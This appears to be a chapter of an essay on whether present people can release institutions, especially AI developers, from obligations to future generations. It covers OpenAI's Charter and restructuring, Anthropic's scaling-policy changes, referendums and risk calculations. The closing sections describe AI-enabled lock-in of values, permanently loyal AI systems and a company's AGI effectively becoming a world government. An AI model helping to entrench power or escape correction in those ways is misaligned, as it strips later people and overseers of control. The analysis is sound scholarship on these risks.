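Israel's parliament, the Knesset, had a Commission for Future Generations from 2001 to 2006. Its commissioner, the judge Shlomo Shoham, could take part in debates, comment on bills and demand information from ministries and state companies. He was also entitled to enough time to prepare his comments, which in practice let him delay legislation. He could have forced an election by holding up the budget. According to Zwarthoed, he used this bargaining power to make the government enact a law on integrating children with special needs into schools.

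A commissioner with that much leverage could make deals, for instance by dropping his objection to a road in return for a law on clean air. The road could then go ahead, but withdrawing the objection would not waive the claims of people the road harmed. The Knesset appointed nobody to succeed Shoham and formally abolished the commission in 2010. Knesset members complained that the commission cost too much and interfered too much with their work.

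A power to delay a decision raises fewer worries about accountability than a power to make it. The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposes that one third of a legislature should be able to postpone a bill that it believes would harm future people, until the next election or a referendum. Voters would then have the final say, after more time to think. But the delay would not give them the power to release the present generation from its obligations to future people if they lacked that power before.

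A 2007 Hungarian law created an independent ombudsman for future generations, and the lawyer Sándor Fülöp took up the post in 2008. The constitution that came into force in 2012 ended the office's independence. Since then, the representative for future generations has been a deputy to the general ombudsman for fundamental rights. The deputy monitors threats to future people's interests, proposes laws and takes part in investigations. He can recommend that the general ombudsman open an investigation or go to the Constitutional Court, but cannot do either himself. In 2013 he dealt with more than 400 complaints and commented on more than 50 legislative proposals.

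The Finnish parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Seventeen members of parliament from different parties sit on it. They study long-term questions, respond to the government's reports about the future and advise other committees, but they do not draft laws or review the budget. They also vote on ordinary bills, including bills that might harm future generations, but they do so as representatives of Finland's present voters.

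The Welsh commissioner has a stronger legal basis than the Finnish committee but still has no veto. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 makes the commissioner a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs. The commissioner advises public bodies, reviews how they take account of the long term and makes recommendations. After a review, a public body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendations unless it has a good reason not to or decides to deal with the problem another way.

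The first Welsh commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a planned motorway around Newport, which the Welsh government dropped in 2019. The first minister cited its cost and environmental impact, so it is unclear how much her opposition mattered. If she had supported the motorway, her approval would not have bound anyone it later harmed, because the Act requires the commissioner to protect future people's ability to meet their needs and gives her no power to surrender that ability on their behalf.

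According to Zwarthoed, the legal scholar Christopher Stone suggested that international guardians for future generations might have the authority to waive those generations' rights if circumstances required it. Such a guardian might let a country drain a marsh if the country restored a larger one nearby. But the guardian would have to meet the conditions drawn from trust law as well as hold the title of representative.

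### The United Nations and the European Union

In 1992 Malta proposed an international guardian who would "plead for future generations" at institutions around the world but make no decisions. Governments did not take up the idea. A similar proposal for a United Nations representative failed at the Rio+20 summit in 2012, despite strong support from the European Union. Opponents argued that it would threaten national sovereignty, add to bureaucracy and favour the future too much over the present.

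The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a wider agreement, the Pact for the Future. The declaration defines future generations as those that do not yet exist and will inherit the planet. Governments committed themselves to considering future generations' interests in their decisions, but the declaration is not legally binding. It noted the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations to support its implementation, and provided for a high-level review meeting in the Assembly session that begins in 2028.

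The European Commission gained its first commissioner for intergenerational fairness, Glenn Micallef, in December 2024. In autumn 2025, while preparing a strategy on fairness between generations, the Commission brought together about 150 randomly chosen citizens to make recommendations. These citizens could say what burdens they would accept themselves, but being randomly chosen did not give them authority to accept burdens for people in 2400.

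Governments made the commitments in the UN declaration together, and they could agree to abandon them. That would remove a political promise but would not release governments from anything they owed to future people before 2024.

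## What AI developers have promised, and who has released them so far

Companies that build advanced AI have also made promises that could protect people not yet born. Some of the best known come from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Some of their promises are in founding documents that a state official can enforce, and the rest are in statements and policies that the companies wrote and can rewrite.

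### OpenAI's mission and Charter

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware non-profit corporation. Its mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The mission is also in the non-profit's certificate of incorporation, so the directors have a legal duty to pursue it, and Delaware's attorney general can take them to court if they don't.

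The Charter also states that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests before her own. The wording is legal, but the Charter is a public statement and does not give every human being a trust beneficiary's right to sue.

The Charter's most specific promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI made this promise because it worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race that left no time for safety.

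Suppose that in 2027 a careful rival has a 60 per cent chance of building AGI by 2029. Under OpenAI's Charter, the company should then stop competing with that rival and offer to help. But the Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements and appoints nobody outside the company to judge whether a rival is careful enough or close enough to building AGI.

OpenAI has cited this promise as a reason to trust the company. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the promise, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align OpenAI's incentives with a good outcome.

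Neither the mission nor the Charter mentions future generations. The phrase "all of humanity" could include them, and they would be among those who benefit most if the promise to stop racing prevented a lasting disaster.

### How OpenAI changed its own wording

American charities describe their mission on a yearly tax return, and OpenAI has often changed its description. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Gioino (2026) reports that the company eventually removed the word "safely". In *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, Willison (2026) found that the 2024 return cut the description to one sentence about benefiting all of humanity.

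This matters less than the headline suggests, because the certificate of incorporation legally defines the mission and the tax return only summarises it. In October 2025, Delaware's attorney general still described the mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

The status of the promise to assist a rival is more doubtful. In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which lists five principles to guide the company's work: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter or repeat the promise. Altman does expect that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but a company can do that while still competing.

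Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That may be the company's current view, but Altman did not say he was withdrawing the promise, and the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. He did say that the principles might change and that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why, but this openness would give the public no part in the decision.

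### The attorneys general and the restructuring of 2025

By 2024 OpenAI was doing most of its work through a for-profit subsidiary that its non-profit controlled. It then proposed a structure in which the non-profit would no longer oversee the business. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities, partly because the people a charity serves usually cannot sue it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on 9 October 2024 and worked with Rob Bonta, the attorney general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

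In April 2025 a number of non-profits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI replied in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained serious misconceptions. By then it had agreed to leave the non-profit in control of a new public benefit corporation, a company that may make profits for shareholders but must also pursue a stated public purpose.

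Neither attorney general endorsed the final plan as the best one for the public. They agreed not to object to it, on conditions set out in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones were:

- The non-profit appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
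- The company has the same mission as the non-profit.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the non-profit can stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The chair of that committee sits on the non-profit's board but not on the company's.

In return, OpenAI could give investors ordinary shares without the old cap on their returns. The non-profit received about 26 per cent of the company, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. Jennings hired an investment bank to help her judge the transaction, and one of her aims was to get the non-profit a fair price.

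Delaware required the company to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission, which gives the promise to assist a rival some official backing. California required the company to publish the Charter. OpenAI must also give California 21 days' notice before the non-profit consents to certain changes. These include any change to the company's mission, but not a rewrite of the Charter.

Some of these protections could end without a public decision. California's condition on control applies only while the non-profit holds a special class of shares, and the non-profit's board decides whether to give them up. OpenAI and California's attorney general can also terminate the memorandum if both agree in writing. In the memorandum, Bonta "expressly reserves all rights and waives none", so he did not promise to overlook anything OpenAI might have done wrong.

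The officials involved had different ideas of whom OpenAI was supposed to serve. Jennings legally represented the non-profit's beneficiaries, whom her office identified as "all of humanity". Bonta signed on behalf of the people of California. *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) welcomed a non-profit "focusing on Americans' best interests". Of these three groups, only "all of humanity" includes a person born in Kenya in 2100.

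Neither state's document mentions future people. The Delaware announcement comes closest when it refers to the non-profit sustaining its mission "far into the future". The documents also don't record anyone having the separate job of representing the unborn, as the trustee with his own barrister did in *Swan*.

Critics doubted that the conditions would work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quotes Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen, who called the non-profit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. One possible counterexample is the non-profit board's dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal power to overrule the business, but Altman was back within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave.

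Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, objected to the deal. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reports his lawyer's argument that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct". The memorandum did not resolve that dispute, because it applied only to OpenAI and California and did not settle anyone's rights in other cases.

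### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, such as an AI model directly causing thousands of deaths (Anthropic, 2023). The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and required stronger protections for more capable models. If Anthropic could build a model before it could meet the safety requirements for that model's level, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

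To know when to pause, Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months, and each time the effective computing power used in training grew fourfold. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. For example, if a model in training came close to being able to give terrorists serious help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic could not yet protect the model from theft, the company would pause training until it could. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

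In the first version, Anthropic also wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, this "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It wanted to avoid a race to the bottom in which each company excused its own risks by pointing to the others'.

Anthropic made the promise publicly, but not in a contract. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it told the British government that it was adopting the rules unilaterally. From the start, its board of directors could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that chooses some of the directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Even so, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

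Anthropic did not name future people as beneficiaries. Its example of a catastrophe, one that causes thousands of deaths, might harm only the living. But it added that some catastrophes could be far worse, and its rules for users had to forbid content that could severely threaten "the continued existence of humankind".

### How Anthropic removed the promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer contained the general promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends strict safeguards for everyone but states that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

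Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise*.

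Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances involving "highly capable" models, which it defines for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
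| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table does not cover a close race in which some competitors are careless. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to pause in that situation if its own safeguards were inadequate, and the new policy does not. Anthropic gave this kind of race as its reason for the change.

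Anthropic mostly offers information in place of the old promise. It commits to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. It also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public targets, not "hard commitments".

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, defends the change. It points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee accepts that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", like Ulysses.

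The 2023 text supports this defence only in part. It allowed a substantial loosening in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development. Ordinary commercial competition is far less serious than that. By 2025, Anthropic had added a broader warning that it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. People who relied on the promise in 2025 therefore had more notice than those who relied on it in 2023.

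Anthropic released itself from the rule, in that its own chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its own board approves them. The change counts as a revision, which would leave the protection in place, only if a careful company reduces the overall danger more by continuing than by stopping.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the nearest thing to a representative of future people, since it exists to keep Anthropic focused on humanity's long-term benefit. The board must consult the Trust about changes to the policy but doesn't need its approval. The Trust has more power over some individual decisions. If Anthropic wants to go ahead mainly because other companies' systems already pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve its risk report.

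Governments have since turned parts of such policies into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, which then served as a foundation for rules in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a significant change, they must publish the new version and their reasons within thirty days. A company can therefore drop a commitment in its framework without anyone's permission, provided it discloses the change. Anthropic had amended its policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect.

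### Proposals to let the public decide

With both companies, the public could at most petition or complain. Other proposals would give it more control. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its early signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI research. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in".

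The statement is a non-binding proposal. It does not specify which public has to agree, or whether a referendum, a parliamentary vote or an opinion poll would count. If 70 per cent of Americans accepted superintelligence and 70 per cent of Indians rejected it, supporters of the statement could disagree about whether to lift the ban. The statement lists human extinction, which would affect every later generation, among the risks, but it contains no mention of future generations and no provision for representing them. The scientific condition may protect them better than the public one, because a system that is safe for the living may well be safer for their descendants too.

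Altman also wrote in his principles that "democratic processes" should settle key decisions about AI, and that AI laboratories should not make them alone. He did not say which decisions he meant or how people would vote on them.

Californians can put a proposed law to a popular vote by collecting enough valid signatures (546,651 for the November 2026 ballot), and campaigners have tried to use this process against or alongside AI developers. In late 2025, critics of OpenAI's restructuring filed a proposal for a state board that could review and reverse such conversions. In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, combined their rival proposals on children's use of AI chatbots. The state board proposal is more relevant to release, because it would have let living Californians reopen a settlement that their attorney general had accepted, while the chatbot proposal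 concerned children who are already alive. Only registered voters can sign the petitions or vote on the proposals, which excludes both those children and the unborn.

Surveys suggest that most Americans would not want to release developers from safety obligations. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should give priority to keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this meant developing AI more slowly, or to developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer such rules. Eighty per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed.

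The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI, asked 2,000 American adults about the technology in autumn 2025. It reported that 64 per cent thought nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI on certain conditions with people who would never accept it, so it does not show how many would agree to lift a ban if scientists were satisfied.

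Neither survey asked people to answer on behalf of future generations. The Gallup question combined AI safety with data security, so a respondent who preferred strict rules may have been thinking of her descendants or of her own personal data.

### The White House accord and Anthropic's delay

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its signatories were an elected president and the companies making the promises, so nobody signed on behalf of future people.

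Anthropic's chief executive had asked for more than this earlier that month and did so again in November in a new essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposed a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators with access like that of employees, limit how far AI systems could build their own successors, and control the pace of the most advanced work. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) explains that regulators could block a dangerous model's training and use inside the company, not just its sale. A developer that wanted to go ahead would then have to satisfy a public authority as well as its own board.

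According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had already paused the general release of new advanced models and put off the early training of its next one from November to January. The company would also wait fourteen days before using a newly trained model to research future models. Amodei called the delays costly and said no safety incident had caused them. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, so outside investors now bore part of the cost.

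So Anthropic was pausing some of its work nine months after it removed its general promise to pause. While it lasts, a voluntary delay may protect people about as much as a promised one. But Anthropic can end these measures whenever it chooses until a law or a new commitment covers them. Amodei described them as first steps that the company hoped to "formalize over time", and he still thought that stopping AI development altogether was neither feasible nor desirable.

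## Whether a vote or a government could release an AI developer

Anthropic itself ended its general promise to pause. A developer might feel more secure if the public released it from such a promise. Suppose a developer has promised not to deploy a powerful new system until independent evaluators show that the chance of it killing everyone is below one in 10,000. The system is ready and could greatly speed up medical research, but the evaluators put the risk at 10 per cent. Voters or legislators who want the cures then tell the developer to go ahead.

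If further work brought the risk below one in 10,000, the developer would need no release, because it would have kept its promise. Most Americans seem to want something like this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three-quarters of American adults want strong regulation of AI and prefer oversight like that of medicines to self-regulation. A drug regulator approves a drug when the evidence is good enough and does not ask patients to vote on waiving that requirement.

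### A national referendum

Suppose 60 per cent of voters in the developer's country approve the deployment. The Ash Center (2024), a Harvard research centre, argues that it is "self-evidently undemocratic" to let a few companies decide alone whether to pursue AGI, because no board of directors can represent everyone whose life it would change. A referendum would represent more of those people than a board does. But the argument mainly supports a public power to stop the developer, and stopping it does not release anyone from an obligation. To let the developer go ahead despite its promise, the voters would need the power to waive other people's claims.

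The developer made its promise to the public, so people born in 2060 may have no claim under that promise. But the developer already had a duty not to expose people to a serious risk of death. Everyone the system could kill has a claim under that duty, including foreigners and people not yet born. The duty would remain even if voters released the developer from its promise.

Each person who votes yes can accept the risk for herself, but not for the 40 per cent who vote no. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge that has begun to open and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump it. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. If three of five passengers said yes, few people would think that the other two had agreed to it.

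Häggström doubts that the medical idea of informed consent suits large engineering projects. If everyone had a veto, hardly any such project could go ahead, but without one, some people bear risks they have refused. He asks instead for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. This is a reasonable demand, but the voters who lost such an election would still not have released the developer. A country that builds a bridge also imposes risks on people who voted against the bridge. It can defend doing so on the grounds that the risks are tiny and the benefits widely shared, but that defence would not cover a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone.

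The voters are also poor proxies for people who cannot vote. They want the cures for themselves, so they do not meet the conditions drawn from trust law.

### A national legislature

A legislature could decide more carefully by hearing evidence for months and appointing someone to argue for children and future people. It could also repeal any law that restricts the developer, but as with the levy for guarding nuclear waste, this would end only the legal duty.

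A legislature is in one respect less suited than the voters to release an AI developer from its obligation, because the legislature shares that obligation. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts, who assigned primary responsibility for most AI risks both to developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A legislature that excused the developer would therefore excuse itself from part of its duty to protect people.

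A catastrophe would also harm people beyond the borders where a government has authority. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI. If so, other countries could object to the deployment, just as they can object when a state leaves its emissions unchecked.

A vote could reasonably settle whether the developer's risk limit should be one in 10,000 or one in 100,000, as it could for the safety standard of a nuclear waste store. A limit of 10 per cent is far outside that range. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* notes that many frameworks for managing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

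The legislature might order the developer to deploy the system instead of merely allowing it. The people at risk would still not have released anyone from a duty to them, so the developer would be legally required to do what it morally should not. The legislators would share the blame for any disaster.

### A vote of everyone alive

A worldwide vote would at least include foreigners. The website *Should we build ASI* describes such a vote on whether to build artificial superintelligence, given a 90 per cent chance of a world without disease and a 10 per cent chance of extinction. Developers may build it only if a majority says yes. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström thinks developers should obtain the consent of at least "a solid majority of the world's population". He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

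Nobody has ever held such a vote. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* suggests that AI companies could use their models to run a global discussion and draft a constitution for AI that most people would accept. The article concedes that the result would have limited legitimacy, but rightly adds that every constitutional tradition we now accept began by excluding people. This is a fair reason not to demand perfection. But women who could not vote in early elections had daughters who could, and who changed the laws. People born in 2060 can change a decision made now only if it leaves them alive and able to do so.

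Even if every adult on earth voted to release an AI developer from its obligation to prevent a catastrophe, children would still have claims against it, as would anyone born between the deployment and a later disaster. This obligation is also indivisible, like maintaining the dam that protected the valley, because the developer cannot deploy a system that endangers only the people who accepted the danger. The developer would therefore have to make the system just as safe as it had to before the vote.

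### What a voter gains by saying yes

A simple calculation shows why the living might vote yes, and why their vote is poor evidence of what later people would accept. Suppose a voter can expect to live L more years. If the deployment succeeds, she gains G years on top of that, and if it fails, she dies at once. With a probability p of failure, her expected remaining years are (1 − p)(L + G) if the developer deploys the system and L if it never does. Deployment gives her more expected years when

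(1 − p)(L + G) > L, which means p < G/(L + G).

With L = 40 and G = 20, the limit is 20/60, or one third. The limit for other people depends on how long they would live anyway and how much they stand to gain.

| Person | Years left (L) | Years gained (G) | Highest risk worth taking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elderly voter | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| Middle-aged voter | 40 | 20 | 33% |
| Young child | 75 | 20 | 21% |
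| Middle-aged voter, if medicine could stop ageing | 40 | 1,360 | 97% |
| Someone who would get the benefits anyway | 60 | 0 | 0% |

If adults cared only about their own expected years, nearly all of them would accept the developer's 10 per cent risk. At that risk, a voter with forty years left would increase her expected years if success added just four and a half. Voters may be more cautious than this. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, although the bet leaves their expected years unchanged. Many also care about what happens after they die.

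The last row describes many future people. Suppose caution would delay the deployment by twenty years, to the late 2040s. Someone born in 2060 would have the new medicines from birth whether the developer waited or deployed the system now, so she would gain nothing from deploying early. But if a hidden fault in the early system killed everyone in 2080, she would lose the rest of her life. The early deployment might also change who is born, so the comparison has to be about whoever is alive in 2060 rather than one particular woman.

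If the system instead killed everyone within a week, nobody would be born in 2060 to object, but this lack of objections would not support the voters' claim that later people would have agreed with them.

### Bostrom's case for speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom develops this kind of calculation in much more detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die eventually. He assumes that people have forty years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept death rates as low as those of healthy twenty-year-olds, they could expect about 1,400 more years. Deploying it at once would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 per cent.

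This compares deployment now with no deployment ever. When Bostrom allows for waiting, he assumes that safety research reduces the risk each year while people continue to die of other causes. The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

where p₀ is the risk now, r is how fast it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are yearly death rates before and after a successful deployment (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, waiting is not worthwhile. When the risk falls by 10 per cent of its current level each year, a risk of 20 per cent justifies waiting eight months, and a risk of 50 per cent justifies waiting over nine years. Below about 19 per cent, the best choice is to deploy at once, so on this model the living should want the developer in our case to go ahead.

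Bostrom's later models support more caution. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system exists, when researchers can test it, and in many of these models the best choice is to pause for months or a few years at that point. Our developer has reached this stage, so even voters who care only about living people might do better to wait a while.

The right time also differs between people. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier date, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. An electorate of pensioners could therefore vote differently from an electorate of students on the same system, and neither vote would show what people with no reason to hurry would want.

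In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately leaves future people out of the analysis and does not draw policy recommendations from it. He notes that his 2003 work showed that very long delays could be best if the aim was to protect all possible future generations. In an online discussion of the paper, he added that he would not argue that considering only existing people was the correct approach, and that he saw it as one part of a more complicated view.

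Häggström objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent and leaves concern for future generations out of his calculations. The omission of consent matters more here. A patient who chooses heart surgery risks her own life, and her surgeon needs her permission even if the operation is clearly good for her. Bostrom calculates whether developing AI would be good for the average living person. A government could cite his results to claim that moving quickly would benefit its citizens, but not to claim that anyone had released the developer from its duty to everyone else.

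### The case for allowing a release

Delay can also harm future people, which is a serious argument on the other side. While the developer waits, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that a safe and very capable AI system might have prevented could end the human future. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs this background risk against the risk of the system itself. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors would rationally accept greater risks than humanity as a whole should.

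Suppose the risk from the developer's system starts at 10 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Suppose also that other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year until the system is in use, and that a successful deployment ends those dangers. The chance that humanity survives then depends on when the developer deploys the system.

| When the developer deploys | Risk from the system | Chance that humanity survives |
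| --- | --- | --- |
| At once | 10% | 90% |
| After about 22 years | 0.9% | 97% |
| After about 66 years, when it meets the promised limit | 0.01% | 94% |

On these invented figures, waiting twenty-two years is much better for the future than deploying at once, although in Bostrom's simplest model more than two-fifths of the people now alive would die in the meantime. But keeping the promise strictly is worse for the future than deploying at a risk of about 1 per cent. If the other dangers were ten times greater, the best wait would be only about sixteen months.

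A developer might also mistakenly promise to rely on a test that later turns out not to detect dangerous behaviour, or to wait for a kind of proof that nobody can produce. If nobody could ever change such a promise, executives in 2026 would be deciding what medicines people could have in 2126. This resembles Jefferson's complaint about the dead governing the living.

A developer's promise burdens later generations less than a constitution does, because it binds only the developer. People in 2126 could still build their own systems, subject to their own duties to others, and accept risks that fell only on themselves. But if one company controlled the only system that could cure a disease, its promise might in practice keep everyone from getting the cure, so there must be some way to correct the promise.

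### Revising the promise instead

The developer can correct a mistaken promise without a release from future people, if the change keeps them at least as safe. This would be a revision. To prevent developers from misusing the idea, a revision should meet four conditions:

- Later people face no greater overall danger than they would if the developer kept the original promise.
- The reason for the change is evidence about safety, not cost or impatience.
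- Someone independent of the developer, and with no stake in an early deployment, checks that evidence.
- The developer returns to the old limit if the evidence turns out to be wrong.

In the example, raising the limit from one in 10,000 to one in 100 could pass the first condition, because it raises the chance of survival from 94 to 97 per cent. Deploying immediately would fail, because it lowers the chance to 90 per cent. A referendum would not change either result, but voters could still choose between two plans that protect later people equally well, such as testing by a public laboratory or by a private one.

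One objection is that anyone could describe a waiver as a revision. The developer might say that its promise was always meant to benefit humanity, and that deploying at a 10 per cent risk serves that purpose because it would bring cures. If the purpose were that vague, almost any change would count as a revision. But the promise was to prevent a catastrophe. Better medicine for people in 2030 does not make up for a greater risk of killing people in 2080, so the change removes protection even if the developer calls it a revision.

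Competition makes the distinction harder to apply. Suppose a careless rival will soon deploy a system with a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, and our developer can prevent this only by first deploying its own system, which has a 10 per cent risk. Going ahead would then halve the danger. This could be a genuine revision, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for removing its promise to pause. But the argument depends on a forecast about the rival, made by a company that profits if people believe it. If the rival was never close to finishing, or would have agreed to stop, our developer has only added a 10 per cent risk.

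The fourth condition does not help much in that case, since a developer cannot go back to the old limit after a catastrophe. Before the deployment, the independent reviewer would have to be confident about the rival and consider safer responses, such as a joint pause. Bostrom thinks two leading projects might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their data centres were idle. If such a pause was possible, the rival's carelessness would not justify the deployment.

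Revising an obligation therefore does not always amount to waiving it, but it will if developers judge their own forecasts. If the evidence does not show whether a change would protect later people, the developer should keep the original limit, because a mistaken delay is usually easier to correct than a mistaken deployment.

### A release that risks extinction

Whether the living may release a developer from an obligation also depends on what could go wrong. A release that risks extinction is the hardest to justify, because nobody would be left to reverse it.

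A vote to accept one such risk would also be little evidence that voters would accept the next. Häggström discusses the "Faust parameter", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Aaronson put his own at 2 per cent, and Häggström points out that a company might apply that limit separately to each new model. If 35 deployments each carried an independent 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.98³⁵, or slightly less than half, and voters who accepted a 2 per cent risk once would not have agreed to those odds.

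### A release that risks permanent arrangements

Suppose the danger is that the developer's system will make some of today's rules or values permanent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes value lock-in as a system's values or procedures becoming so entrenched that they resist change. If today's values contain mistakes, as past values did, lock-in could prevent later people from correcting them.

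Human rulers have usually had to worry about whether their supporters would stay loyal. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime could secure the permanent loyalty of AI systems much more easily, and that with their help the constitution of a world government might last for an extremely long time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* explains how a single company might gain such power. The first project to build AGI would have to choose the principles its systems followed, and its board would probably make the final decision. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, the board could in effect become a world government.

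Others expect a more gradual loss of control. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), a speculative paper, describes a scenario in which officials in 2026 build their values into systems that allocate public resources. By 2050 people's values have changed, but the systems still apply the old ones, and people cannot see or change the systems' specifications.

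Unlike a catastrophe, this kind of failure might leave people healthy and rich. But even if the voters chose good values, they would have taken away their successors' freedom to choose differently, which Paine thought no parliament had the authority to give up. A legislature could let the developer's system run a welfare agency for ten years and then decide whether to renew the contract, but it could not rightly approve a system that no later legislature could switch off.

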